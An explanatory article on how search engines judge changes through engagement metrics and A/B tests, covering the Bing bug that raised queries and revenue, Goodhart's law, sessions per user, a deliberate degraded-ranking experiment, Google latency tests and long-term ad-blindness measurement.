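# Engagement metrics that reward worse search results

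## How search engines measure success

Companies that run search engines change them constantly, and they decide which changes to keep largely by tracking how often people search, what they click and how much advertisers pay as a result. These measures, called engagement metrics, are inexpensive to collect, but some of them can rise when results get worse, because a user who cannot find what she wants will often search again. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug made the search results much worse and both queries and revenue rose.

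Much of what outsiders know about how search companies operate comes from the antitrust case that the US government and most of the states brought against Google. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in general search. His *Memorandum Opinion* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2024) found that Google handled nearly 90% of American searches in 2020 and Bing about 6%. It also describes how a search engine works. Programs crawl the web and store what they find in an index, which in Google's case covers hundreds of billions of pages. For each search, the engine pulls tens of thousands of candidates from the index, scores several hundred of them closely, and shows the best ten or so in an order called the ranking.

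### One evening of searching

Suppose that Anna, who has flat feet, wants a pair of running shoes. The times and sums here are invented.

| Time | What Anna types | What she does next |
|---|---|---|
| 19:00 | running shoes flat feet | Clicks an unpaid link, reads for twenty seconds, comes back |
| 19:02 | running shoes flat feet | Clicks nothing |
| 19:04 | stability running shoes | Clicks an ad and buys a pair |
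| 19:20 | 10 km in miles | Reads the answer at the top of the page, clicks nothing |

Each line that Anna submits is a query, and each query returns a results page. She has submitted four queries but only three *distinct queries*. Bing used figures from the market-research firm comScore, which counted consecutive repeats of the same query by the same user within half an hour as one. All four queries belong to one *session*, which starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. If Anna searches again at breakfast, she starts a second session and raises *sessions per user*, which measures how often the average user comes back in a given period.

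Anna had two tasks that evening, the shoes and the conversion. The search engine's logs record queries and clicks, so someone has to guess from these where one task ended and the next began. Kohavi and colleagues thought distinct queries per task was the better measure, but it was hard to calculate, so they used distinct queries per session instead. Anna's figures are three per session and one and a half per task.

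Search engines log more than *clicks*. They also record whether and how quickly a user returns to the results page, where the pointer hovers and how far the user scrolls. Anna's return after twenty seconds suggests that the page she opened disappointed her. Two of her searches ended in *abandonment*, which means that she clicked nothing. At 19:02 she found nothing worth opening, but at 19:20 she found her answer on the results page itself, which is called good abandonment. A count of clicks can't distinguish between these two cases.

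Search engines also measure revenue. If the shoe shop pays two dollars for Anna's click on its ad, *revenue per query* is two dollars divided by her four queries, or 50 cents (Google usually quotes the figure per thousand queries). *Revenue per user* is two dollars for the evening.

Suppose instead that the first link at 19:00 is the right one. Anna finds her shoes and never sends the second or third query. Her distinct queries fall from three to two and the engine's revenue falls from two dollars to nothing, although she has had a better evening. The example shows only that both metrics can fall when the user is better served. It is invented, so it cannot show how often this happens, and in the original version the ad did get Anna her shoes.

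### Ads and organic results on one page

The unpaid links are called *organic results*. The engine ranks them for relevance, and nobody can buy a place among them. Most searches produce no ads. Mehta found that Google treats about 80% of its queries as noncommercial and does not try to earn money from them. The other 20% suggest an interest in a product or service, and ads usually appear at the top of the page for those queries. Text ads look much like organic results but are labeled "Sponsored", and Google's policy allows at most four text ads on a page. Shopping ads, which show a photograph and a price, can also appear. On a phone, everything is in a single column, so every ad above the organic results pushes them further down. A witness from the retailer Home Depot told the court that the page has "limited real estate" and that a company that fills more of it is more likely to get the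 click.

The advertiser pays only if the user clicks. Showing an ad earns the engine nothing, and a click on an organic result earns it nothing either. Google sells the places in an auction that runs in the split second between the query and the results page, and it scores each text ad by a formula:

LTV = bid × pCTR − β

LTV stands for long-term value, the bid is the advertiser's offer for a click, and pCTR is the predicted click-through rate, Google's estimate of the chance that this user will click this ad. The last term, β, stands for "blindness" and is an attempt to account for how users will engage with ads in future. If β is the same for both ads, a two-dollar bid with a 20% chance of a click (40 cents) beats a three-dollar bid with a 10% chance (30 cents). The winner pays a price that depends on the runner-up, rather than its own bid, and Google can move that price by adjusting the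 auction.

The revenue from a results page depends on how many ads it shows, how much each click costs the advertiser, and how likely the user is to click an ad. That likelihood depends partly on the organic results below the ads, because a user who has already seen the link she needs has less reason to try an ad.

### A/B tests

People who build search engines often misjudge their own ideas. Kohavi and colleagues, who ran Microsoft's experiments, reported that only about a third of the ideas tested there improved the metric they were supposed to improve. Companies therefore usually try out a change in an *A/B test*, which randomly assigns users to a control group that keeps the existing version or a treatment group that gets the changed one. Each user stays with the same version on every visit. The company then computes its metrics for each user, averages them within each group and compares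 the averages. Because users were assigned at random, a difference too large for chance to explain is attributed to the change. By convention, a difference meets this standard if two identical versions would produce one at least as large in no more than about one test in twenty.

Companies run many of these tests. Google executive Jerry Dischler said the company does "roughly a thousand experiments per year" on the quality of search ads alone, according to the Department of Justice's slides for the later phase of the Google case.

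Two versions usually differ in several ways; the new one may bring more clicks but fewer return visits, for example. Companies therefore need an *overall evaluation criterion*, the metric or weighted combination of metrics used to decide whether a change goes ahead. This criterion is sometimes easy to choose. Microsoft's property site, MSN Real Estate, tested six designs of a "find a home" box that sent visitors to partner sites for a fee. Because these fees were the site's main income, the criterion was average revenue per user, and the winning design raised revenue by almost 10%.

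When somebody types "Mahjong", a search engine has to decide whether an encyclopedia article or a site where they can play the game should come first. An experiment can settle this only after people have agreed which user behaviour counts as success. If they agree on the wrong behaviour, even a perfectly run experiment will lead them to choose the wrong ranking.

Most A/B tests last a week or a few weeks. While a test runs, some users get the worse version, and the release of a good change to everyone is delayed. The uncertainty around an average normally shrinks as more users enter a test, but Kohavi and colleagues found that it did not for several of Bing's key metrics, so running a test longer added no statistical power.

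The company's goals span years. Bing's executives wanted a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search. Kohavi and colleagues argued that the guiding aim should be customer lifetime value, which is roughly everything a user will bring in before leaving for good. Nobody can observe that in three weeks. A user annoyed by bad results may take months to switch, or may never do so. Mehta found that many users stay with whichever engine came preset on their device. An A/B test also can't show whether an engine is gaining or losing users overall, because the experimenters decide how many people go into each group.

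The search engine must then choose a *proxy*, a quantity it can measure now that stands in for the goal. Bing made sessions per user a key part of its criterion, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often. This is plausible, and the metric is certainly better than counting queries. But it was an assumption that a better experience would lead to more users in the long run, as Kohavi and colleagues acknowledged.

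### Ratings by trained judges

A company can also ask people whether the results are any good. Pandu Nayak, who led Google's search quality team, described its method in sworn testimony in October 2023, recorded in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24* (2023). He said Google's most important quality measure was the *information satisfaction* score, or IS, which runs from 0 to 100. About 16,000 raters around the world contributed to it, and each had to study a public 160-page rulebook and pass a test on it. The raters looked at a sample of real queries with their results and judged whether each result was relevant to the query and whether it came from a reliable source. Google combined their judgments into a score for each query and then into one for the whole sample. To illustrate the scale, Nayak said that removing all of Wikipedia from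 Google's index would lower the score by about half a point.

Google also used IS to compare itself with rivals. Ben Gomes, a former head of Google Search, testified that raters saw stripped-down versions of two engines' results side by side for a random selection of queries (US District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial*, 2023).

Nayak said Google pays thousands of raters, even though millions of users provide clicks for free, because live experiments can be "extremely misleading". He said page quality was "a little anticorrelated with clicks" and gave the example of clickbait, a poor page with a headline that people cannot resist. A search engine that followed clicks would promote such pages. When Google demoted them, its live experiments tended to look worse even though, in his view, the results had improved.

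Testimony that clicks mislead suited Google's defence, because the government's case rested partly on the claim that Google's enormous store of click data gave it an advantage no rival could match. Mehta later found that user data improves quality at every stage of search. That finding is compatible with the testimony, since clicks can be excellent data for building a ranking system and still be a bad way to measure its quality. The clickbait problem is also plausible, even though Google had an interest in raising it.

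The ratings also have weaknesses. Raters judge other people's queries and have to infer what those people wanted. Nayak pointed out that "Bank of America" typed on a computer usually means online banking, while on a phone it often means the nearest cash machine. The layout raters see also matters. Edward Fox, Google's expert witness, testified that Google had decided some years earlier to run all its rater experiments with the mobile layout. The Department of Justice (2023) cited his testimony in its trial slides to argue that the scores understated Bing's quality. The department was arguing its own case, but Mehta did find that Bing came close to Google on desktop computers and fell well behind only on phones.

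### Goodhart's law

An IS score, like a click count, is a proxy, and Google's search staff set goals every year for raising it. The general worry about such goals is known as *Goodhart's law*. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about audits of British universities, gave the law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s, writing that the more weight a social indicator carries in decisions, the more likely it is to be corrupted and to distort the process it is meant to monitor. Later writers have distinguished several ways this can happen.

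## The Bing ranking bug that raised queries and revenue

In or before 2012, a bug in an experiment at Bing gave some users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10%, and revenue per user rose by over 30%. By the goals of Bing's executives, these were large improvements. Kohavi and colleagues describe this case first among the five puzzling experiments in their paper.

Both effects are huge for a search engine. Bing (2013) reported in a blog post that its experiments quite often shift revenue by 1% unintentionally. *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) reports that the best revenue-raising idea in Bing's history, a new way of displaying ad headlines, raised revenue by 12%. The bug raised revenue by two and a half times as much.

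In their published account, Kohavi and colleagues don't say what the bug was, how bad the results looked, when the experiment ran, how long it lasted or how many users it included. They give no margin of error for either figure and no data on abandonment or clicks on organic results. So nobody outside Microsoft can check the analysis or work out how much the rankings must worsen to produce effects of this size.

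There are still good reasons to believe the result. The bug occurred inside an A/B test, which randomly assigned users to the poor results. A logging fault is a more serious worry, since the same paper describes an experiment in which clicks seemed to rise only because a short delay gave browsers more time to report them. But search engines typically route ad clicks through their own servers because revenue depends on the count, so these clicks are much less likely to go missing. Microsoft also had little to gain from reporting that worse search results made it more money.

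### Why both numbers rose

The extra queries came from people who tried again, as Anna did. The extra revenue came from ads, which compete with the organic results for clicks. The bug made the organic results worse, so the ads looked better by comparison, and Kohavi and colleagues say that users clicked them more as a result.

The two published figures suggest that this second effect was larger. Revenue per distinct query rose by about 18% (1.30 / 1.10 ≈ 1.18). The hypothetical figures below apply the same percentages to 1,000 users.

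| | Normal results | Poor results |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct queries | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| Ad revenue | $500 | $650 |
| Revenue per distinct query | 5.0 cents | 5.9 cents |

If each query had still earned 5 cents, the extra 1,000 queries would have brought in $50, about a third of the increase. The other $100 comes from higher earnings per query.

This calculation is rough, partly because both published figures are minimums. The count of distinct queries also leaves out quick repeats of the same words. If the bug led many people to submit the same query twice, the number of results pages rose by more than 10%, and revenue per page rose by less than 18%. Extra searching alone would explain the revenue only if the number of results pages rose by 30%. People may also have retried shopping searches more than other searches, which would have raised the average revenue per query even if nobody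 had become more willing to click an ad. These effects can't be separated without click rates for the ads.

Making a search engine worse does not always raise revenue. Kohavi and Thomke report that Bing deliberately slowed its pages in a series of A/B tests, and that every 100 milliseconds changed revenue by 0.6%, with faster pages earning more. A slow page delays the ads along with everything else, whereas poor organic results leave the ads intact and reduce their competition.

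### Goals that a worse search engine could meet

Many projects at Bing had incentives to increase query share and revenue per search, the executives' two main long-term goals. By the calculation above, the bug raised revenue per search by about 18%. Releasing the buggy version to everyone would probably have raised Bing's query share too, at least at first. If a search engine handles 10 of every 100 searches and its users start searching 10% more, it then handles 11 of every 101, or 10.9%.

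The experimenters couldn't measure query share in a test because they could count Bing's queries but not its rivals', so they used Bing's query count instead. The count is a worse measure because it stays the same when a disappointed Bing user repeats a search on Google, even though Bing's share falls slightly.

Kohavi and colleagues wrote that if Bing's goal were short-term gains in these numbers, "we would intentionally degrade quality". They compared the bug to a shop that raises its prices and takes in more money for a while, then loses its customers to competitors.

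Three of the paper's six authors had co-written a warning about this kind of mistake three years earlier. *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web* (Crook, Frasca and colleagues, 2009) lists as its first pitfall choosing an overall evaluation criterion that makes it "easy to beat the control by doing something clearly 'wrong'" from a business perspective. This suggests looking for the worst change that would still improve a metric before adopting it. Hiding the right answer would raise queries per user, for example, and covering the page with ads might raise revenue per user.

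Amazon seems to have run into the same problem outside search. According to Kohavi (2023), in *A/B Tests*, the company used to judge its marketing emails by the revenue from people who clicked through and bought something. Sending more email could only increase that figure, so Amazon sent far too much. The company first tried to limit how often it emailed each customer, but then a mediocre email today could block a better one tomorrow. Kohavi's team later estimated how much future business Amazon lost when a customer unsubscribed, and subtracted this from the revenue. By the new measure, more than half of the campaigns lost Amazon more business than they brought in.

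In *Puzzling outcomes in A/B testing*, Linden (2012) responded to the Bing case with another example from Amazon, where pop-up ads kept winning A/B tests. The ads stayed up for months before the company could show that they were reducing long-term revenue and making customers less happy. Linden gave no figures and didn't explain how Amazon had shown this. Both Amazon stories are recollections by people who worked there, so they are weaker evidence than the Bing experiment, but they make it less likely that the Bing case was a fluke.

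The email team had a dated record of each unsubscribe, and the company could put a price on it. A search engine gets no such record when someone tired of bad results searches somewhere else next time.

Revenue can also rise when a change helps users. Kohavi and Thomke describe tests in 2013 in which Bing slightly changed the text colours on its results page. Users found what they wanted more often and more quickly, and a repeat with 32 million users gave similar results. Microsoft estimated that the new colours would bring in more than $10 million a year.

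The 12% gain from the new ad headlines also turned out to be genuine. The new version combined each ad's title with the first line of the text below it, according to *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of Kohavi, Tang and Xu's (2020) textbook on A/B testing. Within hours, the high revenue set off an automatic alarm. These alarms usually point to a serious bug, such as one that records revenue twice or displays only the ads and breaks the rest of the page. But Bing repeated the experiment several times and found no significant harm to its main measures of user experience. Revenue alone couldn't have shown that the gain was genuine, since it had risen even further when the search results were broken.

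### Users, sessions and queries per session

To find a better criterion, Kohavi and colleagues split the monthly query count into three parts:

distinct queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

The product can go up for good or bad reasons. It can also fall when the search engine improves, as these invented figures show.

| | Users | Sessions per user | Distinct queries per session | Distinct queries |
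|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 10 | 2.0 | 20,000 |
| People have to search again | 1,000 | 10 | 2.2 | 22,000 |
| People come back more often | 1,000 | 11 | 2.0 | 22,000 |
| People come back more often and finish sooner | 1,000 | 11 | 1.8 | 19,800 |

The second and third rows have the same total, but users are happier only in the third. The last row is probably the best outcome for users, but it has the lowest total. A company that chose changes by their effect on distinct queries would reject it.

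The number of users per month should rise, but in an A/B test the experimenters set it themselves, so they can't use it to judge a change. They can still use it to detect a fault in the test. *Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, 2016) describes a test that should have split its users equally but put 821,588 in one group and 815,482 in the other. Chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 500,000 tests, so the experimenters should stop analysing the results and look for the fault.

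Distinct queries per session should fall, provided that people still complete their tasks. The number may rise because people need more attempts to find something, but it may also fall because they are giving up.

Anna's search for shoes could have counted as one distinct query whether it succeeded or failed. If the first link had been right, she would have bought her shoes after one query. If she had given up after repeating the same words at 19:02, the count would still have been one, because repeats aren't added to the total. The metric can also make a good result look bad. If Anna were so pleased with the answer about miles and kilometres that she looked up two more things before bed, her queries per session would go up.

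Kohavi and colleagues found the same ambiguity in the ads a search engine buys to attract users. An ad may lead to long sessions with many queries because it sends people to mediocre results pages, where they have to keep searching. A search engine would naturally pay more for an ad that produces such sessions.

**Sessions per user** is the key component of Bing's criterion, and it should rise, because satisfied people come back. Extra queries within the same session don't add to the count, so making Anna reword her query no longer improves the score. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count tasks per user, but tasks were hard to identify.

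Under this definition of a session, Anna starts a second one if she gives up on her shoes in the evening and tries again at breakfast. The metric then counts her return the same as a visit from a satisfied user with a new question. This flaw matters less than the problem with query counts if most people who fail try again within half an hour, but Kohavi and colleagues publish no data on how often people wait longer.

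### Sessions per user in practice

Kohavi and colleagues still wanted to increase Bing's revenue, but without harming engagement measures such as sessions per user. Sessions per user is therefore both a goal and a *guardrail metric*, one that must not get worse if a change is to go ahead.

By 2016, Kohavi was calling sessions per user Bing's "north star metric". He also described a limit on ads. Bing agreed on an average amount of screen space for them per query, then tried to earn as much as possible within it. This prevents a team from raising revenue by filling the page with ads. But poor organic results can send more people to the ads without the ads taking up more space, so the limit wouldn't necessarily have stopped the bug, and Bing still needed a measure of the quality of its search results.

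The criterion also became more complicated. Kohavi said in 2016 that Bing changed it every year as its understanding improved. Kohavi, Tang and Xu describe a criterion that weighs revenue against sessions per user and several other measures of user experience. In his 2023 talk, Kohavi said that Bing combined four main metrics into one using weights, and that a typical scorecard had about 2,000 other metrics to help explain why the result had changed.

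A company using a combined criterion must decide how much revenue would justify a given loss of users. Whether worse results pay in the end depends on that amount, and the 2012 paper doesn't give a figure. Kohavi and Thomke thought it obvious that people would eventually switch to another search engine. This is less certain given the finding in the Google case that many users stay with the engine preset on their device, especially if the company has few strong rivals.

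Sessions per user also moves very little. Kohavi reported in 2016 that it improved in only 0.02% of experiments. Kohavi, Tang and Xu say that Bing ran over 10,000 experiments a year, which at that rate would mean only about two improvements a year. Running a test longer doesn't add statistical power for this metric. A team that modestly improves the rankings will therefore usually see no clear change in sessions per user. This makes the metric more useful for blocking seriously bad changes than for choosing between good ones.

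Even a large change in a metric can be hard to interpret. Kohavi describes a redesign of Bing for mobile phones that caused a large drop in sessions per user. The experimenters compared browsers and then operating system versions, and traced the drop to phones running iOS 7. A missing piece of code had disabled a pop-up that asked people whether they wanted to make Bing their search engine. People really were using Bing less, but the search results may have been just as good as before. A company might also raise sessions per user by pestering people to change their default search engine.

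Kohavi and Thomke say that Bing's share of American searches on personal computers rose from 8% in 2009 to 23% by 2017, and they give much of the credit to changes found through experiments. Kohavi ran Microsoft's experiments, so he had an interest in this explanation. Microsoft also presets Bing in its own browser on Windows computers. The rise is consistent with the argument for sessions per user, but it is weak evidence for it because many other things affected Bing's share over those eight years.

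Another part of the 2012 paper has better evidence that bad experiences do lasting harm. Bing used to assign the same groups of people to successive experiments, and the experimenters found that the effects of an old test could persist into a new one. After one 47-day experiment ended, sessions per user still differed between the two groups for about three weeks. In another case, a bug gave people "a really bad experience", and three months later their behaviour still hadn't fully returned to its earlier level. It's unclear from the paper whether this was the bug that raised queries and revenue.

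The published figures also don't include sessions per user while the bug was active. If people came back as often as usual, the 10% rise in distinct queries per user would mean 10% more queries in each session. If sessions per user fell by 2%, queries per session would have risen by about 12%. Both possibilities fit the published figures, so we can't tell from them whether the bug would have been detected from sessions per user during the test. A later test, in which Bing deliberately made its rankings worse, bears more directly on this question.

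## Bing's deliberate test of worse rankings

In early 2011, researchers gave about a million people in the United States worse search results to see how they would react. Song, Shi and Fu describe the experiment in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (2013). They don't name the search engine, but all three worked at Microsoft during the study, and they thank Bing's teams for their help.

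The experiment split 2.2 million users about equally into two groups for 47 days. The control group kept the normal ranking. The treatment group got organic results from an older ranking program with a simpler machine-learning model, while the rest of the page stayed the same. The earlier Bing paper describes the after-effects of a 47-day experiment that may be this one, but Song and colleagues don't say whether it is.

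The older program scored about three points lower on a measure called NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain). Human judges grade each result from 1 (bad) to 5 (perfect), and results near the top of the page count for more. In one common version:

DCG = g₁/log₂2 + g₂/log₂3 + g₃/log₂4 + …

Here g₁ is the grade of the first result, g₂ that of the second, and so on. Dividing by the DCG of the best possible order gives a score of at most 1. Suppose a query has one perfect result, the rest are bad, and only the top three places count. The page scores 1 if the perfect result comes first, 0.67 if it comes third, and 0.35 if it drops out of the top three. If three points means 0.03, as it usually does, the average loss was equivalent to moving the perfect result from first place to third in about one search in eleven.

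So the fault was much milder than "very poor results" implies. Nearly every query had at least one change in its top ten results, but many kept the same top three or five. Some results were still bad. For example, people who searched for "yahoo email" got Yahoo's home page first, followed by a how-to article and a Wikipedia page.

### The first two weeks

On the first day, people in the treatment group submitted 3.66 unique queries per session, against 3.57 in the control group, a gap of 2.5% that was much too large to be chance. The gap then stayed at about 1% for the first two weeks. People in the treatment group also waited less time between queries, and their success rate dropped at once, by roughly 2% to 3.5%. Song and colleagues counted a query as successful if the user clicked a result and stayed there for more than 30 seconds.

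Sessions per user, by contrast, rose for the first three days and then gradually fell, and the cumulative loss took almost two weeks to become statistically significant. According to the paper's conclusion, engagement rose significantly at first, but the results show this only for queries per session. The early rise in sessions could have been chance, or it could have come from people who gave up and tried again more than half an hour later, as Anna might have done at breakfast.

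Over the whole experiment, users in the treatment group searched on an average of 4.500 days, compared with 4.515 in the control group. The difference of a third of one percent was statistically significant and amounted to about 16,000 fewer days of use across the treatment group. The time between a user's first and last active day was about 11 days in both groups, so Song and colleagues found no sign that more people had left for good. This is a weak test, because someone who clears their cookies appears in the logs as a new user.

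A one-week test of the older ranking would therefore have shown more queries per session and no detectable loss of sessions. The bug that raised Bing's revenue probably harmed the results more than the older ranking did, so sessions per user might have exposed it sooner, but the 2011 experiment gives no reason to count on that. Song and colleagues advise running such tests for at least two weeks. Waiting probably helped because the harm grew, not because the measurement became more precise.

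### People who got the worst results

Many people in the treatment group never saw a noticeably bad page, so Song and colleagues looked for queries whose top three results had lost at least 0.6 in NDCG. In the example above, this would mean that the only good result had dropped out of the top three. They found about 450 such queries, then selected people who first submitted one of them after the third week. There were 5,134 of these people in the treatment group and 5,287 in the control group. The control group had submitted the same queries but got better results.

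For three weeks the two groups behaved alike. After that they diverged:

| Measure | First week after a bad query | Later, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | About 5% lower in the first few days | Up to 20% lower |
| Unique queries per user | Higher for six or seven days | Up to 30% lower |
| Length of queries | Longer | Shorter |
| Share of queries with a click | Lower | About the same |
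| Share of navigational queries | Higher after about three days | Up to 40% higher |

People use a navigational query, such as "facebook", to reach a site they already have in mind. Song and colleagues think that people first worked harder to find things, then lost confidence in the engine and used it only for easy searches. The rise in abandonment in the first week fits this account, although the caption of the paper's click chart contradicts the text by describing a rise in clicks before the fall. Nobody asked these users why they changed their behaviour, and the logs don't show whether they took their harder questions elsewhere.

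The "up to" figures come from the worst days. On average, treatment users had about 7% fewer sessions and 9% fewer unique queries after their first bad query than before it. Even 7% seems large, given that 59% of the affected users encountered no more than two of the bad queries. If these queries caused the loss, people who encountered more of them should have cut back further. But they had only about 1% fewer sessions per user than the lightly affected users, and the difference was not significant, which makes the size of the effect less believable than its direction.

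These results support some of the assumptions behind Bing's criterion better than others. Queries per session rose when the rankings got worse, as Kohavi and colleagues expected. Sessions per user eventually fell, which supports using that metric as a sign of satisfaction. Microsoft still used it as a reference for checking a new metric in *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026). But the experiment didn't show that a better search engine gains users in the long run. It also can't confirm that poor results drive people to ads, because Song and colleagues published no revenue data.

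### Predicting who will search less

Two weeks is a long time to give people bad results, so Song and colleagues tried to predict the loss of sessions earlier. They trained a model to predict whether each user would have more sessions in week four than in week three. The model did not distinguish between a fall and no change.

The model was a linear support vector machine, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and predicts "yes" if the total is above a threshold. Its 60 inputs for each user included the number of sessions, queries, clicks and queries without clicks in each of the first three weeks, the average session length, and the change in each measure from one week to another.

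In a sample with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" users, the full model was right 72% of the time. A model that used only the number of sessions did little better than chance. For people who searched less often, Song and colleagues used one week of data to predict the next and got 69%, although their paper's conclusion gives 66%. They don't report how many of these users were a "yes". Before they balanced the sample of frequent users, 59% were a "yes", so a model that always predicted "yes" would have been right 59% of the time on that unbalanced sample.

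Song and colleagues took the importance of clicks as further evidence that good results bring people back. This is a stretch. The number of clicks also measures how much somebody uses the engine. And all fifteen of the weights they list are positive, including those for long sessions and clickless queries. If these signs are real, two supposed symptoms of frustration predict *more* sessions the following week. (The paper may have dropped the minus signs, but it doesn't say so.)

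The model's data also left out anyone who had stopped searching, because a user had to be active in the week whose sessions the model was predicting. Predicting one person's sessions for the next week is different from judging a ranking, and Song and colleagues don't report whether the model could have distinguished the treatment group from the control group after a week, which an experimenter would want to know.

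### Google's slower pages

Google had tested another kind of bad service a few years earlier. It kept the results the same and delivered them late. Brutlag (2009), in *Speed Matters for Google Web Search*, compared users who got a delay with a control group:

| Where the delay came | Delay | Duration | Change in daily searches per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the top of the page | 50 ms | 4 weeks | None reported |
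| Before the top of the page | 100 ms | 4 weeks | −0.20% |
| After the top of the page | 200 ms | 6 weeks | −0.29% |
| After the top of the page | 400 ms | 6 weeks | −0.59% |
| After the ads | 200 ms | 4 weeks | −0.30% |

The loss grew with time. Among people who had the 400-millisecond delay from the start, searches were down 0.44% in the first three weeks and 0.74% in the next three. (*Speed Matters*, Google's own summary (Brutlag, 2009), gives 0.76%.) In the five weeks after Google removed the delay, these people still searched 0.21% less than the control group, which is more than a quarter of the later loss.

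Brutlag's paper omits the number of participants and the margins of error, which matter for effects this small. Still, a controlled experiment is better evidence than the stories that circulated at the time. One of these, reported in the blog post *new google study on speed in search* (2009), was Google executive Marissa Mayer's claim that an accidental half-second delay cut revenue by 20%.

Bing's experiment had a similar result to Google's. Eric Schurman of Bing reported that a two-second slowdown reduced queries per user by 1.8% and revenue per user by 4.3%, according to *The Cost of Latency*, a blog post about his joint presentation with Brutlag. The bug, in contrast, had raised both measures.

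### Trying again and giving up

Brutlag assumed that, other things being equal, more searches mean more satisfied users. The Bing bug shows how badly this assumption can fail, but it was reasonable for his experiments. A slow page still contains the right answer, so users have no new reason to search again, and they have a reason to search less because each query takes longer. Users may lose more time than the delay itself. The trade magazine DBTA's *Experiments in Web Search Performance* reports that when Bing added one second to the page load, people took almost two seconds longer to respond.

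A worse ranking doesn't make each query take longer, but it makes each query less likely to succeed. In *User Adaptation*, Smith and Kantor suggested that people often succeed with poor search systems because they change how they search, and tested the idea by giving 36 people either a standard or a degraded system. If people adapt by searching again, the query count rises.

A simple model shows how the two effects compete. Suppose a user brings T tasks to the engine, each query succeeds with probability p, and after a failure she tries again with probability r. Each task then takes one query, plus another round whenever she fails and retries, which gives:

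queries = T / (1 − r(1 − p))

Delay mainly lowers T and r. Poor ranking lowers p at first, and T later on, as people lose confidence. These figures are invented:

| | Tasks (T) | Chance of success (p) | Chance of retrying (r) | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal service | 100 | 60% | 50% | 125 |
| Slow page | 98 | 60% | 45% | 120 |
| Poor ranking, first week | 100 | 40% | 50% | 143 |
| Poor ranking, later | 85 | 40% | 50% | 121 |

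With the poor ranking, a user's query count stays above normal until she has taken more than an eighth of her tasks elsewhere. The affected users in the 2011 experiment followed this pattern, making more queries for about a week and then fewer. An experiment that ended after the first week would have shown only the increase.

One theory is that people will submit fewer queries and read more results from each when queries take longer. Maxwell and Azzopardi (2014), in *Stuck in traffic*, tested this on 48 undergraduates and found that a delay after each query did not by itself make them read more. They did read more when the total time per query increased, including both the delay and the time they spent on the query itself. This was a laboratory task, and the students couldn't switch to a faster search engine.

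## Experiments on how many ads to show

A search engine can also make its results page worse by adding more ads, and a short A/B test will nearly always favour the change. Each extra ad is another chance to be paid for a click, while the organic results it pushes down the page earn nothing. Linden (2022) explains in *Focus on the Long-term* that the extra ads tend to be worse than the first ones, because a company with more places to fill has to use ads it would otherwise have left out. People still click on poor ads occasionally, which brings in revenue immediately. Most tests end too soon to show whether people later lose trust in the ads.

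Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), of Google's search ads group, found a way to measure that loss of faith. *Focusing on the Long-term* studies how the ads people see change their inclination to click on later ones. It calls a fall in this inclination *ads blindness* and a rise *sightedness*. Anna's ad led to a shop that had the shoes she wanted, so she might be a little quicker to click an ad next time. If it had led to a page of sandals, she might have ignored the ads at the top of the page for a while. The researchers traced both effects to the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked, which they judged by the ad's relevance and the quality of the page it led to.

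### Measuring what users have learned

Suppose Google shows more ads to a group of users for three months. At the end, their click rate differs from the control group's for two reasons. They are seeing more ads, and they have had three months to learn how useful those ads are. The first effect is often much larger than the second, and it shifts with the season and with every other change Google makes to its search engine. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), a summary of their work, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang write that they found it "basically impossible" to correct for these shifts with a statistical model, so they changed the design of the experiment.

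Their first solution was to add a *post-period*, in which both groups get the same ads after the three months are over. If the groups were alike to begin with, any remaining difference in clicks must come from what they saw earlier. The researchers checked this condition by also giving both groups the same ads before the test. The method gives no results until the test has ended, and the difference may start to fade as soon as both groups see the same page.

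The second solution gives a reading every day. Google identifies users by cookies, small files that let a website recognise a browser when it returns. Alongside the long-term group, Google runs a second group that also gets the extra ads, but it redraws this group every day from a large pool of cookies that get the usual ads on almost all other days. On any given day, both groups see the same kind of page, and only the long-term group has had time to get used to it. With invented figures, the position after three months might be:

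| Group | Ads before today | Ads today | Ad clicks per 1,000 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Usual number | Usual number | 100 |
| One-day group | Usual number | More | 104 |
| Long-term group | More | More | 99 |

The one-day group is 4% above the control group, which is the direct effect of the extra ads. The long-term group is about 5% below the one-day group, which is the learned effect. An ordinary A/B test would compare only the long-term group (99) with the control group (100). It would show a 1% drop, but not that two larger effects had nearly cancelled out.

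### A gain that turns into a loss

Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to Google's ad load and ad ranking in this way. In each case, users' willingness to click drifted towards a new level and settled there. The researchers could describe the drift fairly well with an exponential curve:

learned change after t weeks = L × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

L is the eventual change in clicks, and τ is the time it takes to reach about 63% of L. L differed between the ten changes, but one learning rate, and therefore one τ, fitted all of them.

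Revenue equals clicks times the price per click. In an invented example, a click earns 50 cents, so the control group brings in $50 per thousand searches. The extra ads raise clicks by 4% at first, L is −6% and τ is eight weeks.

| Time since the change | Learned change in clicks | Revenue per 1,000 searches | Compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 0% | $52.00 | +4.0% |
| 2 weeks | −1.3% | $51.31 | +2.6% |
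| 8 weeks | −3.8% | $50.03 | +0.1% |
| 13 weeks | −4.8% | $49.49 | −1.0% |
| Eventually | −6.0% | $48.88 | −2.2% |

A two-week test would show a gain of about 3%, and the company would launch the change. The change would start losing money in the ninth week, but total revenue since the launch would stay ahead until about week 21, because the losses would take that long to cancel the early gains.

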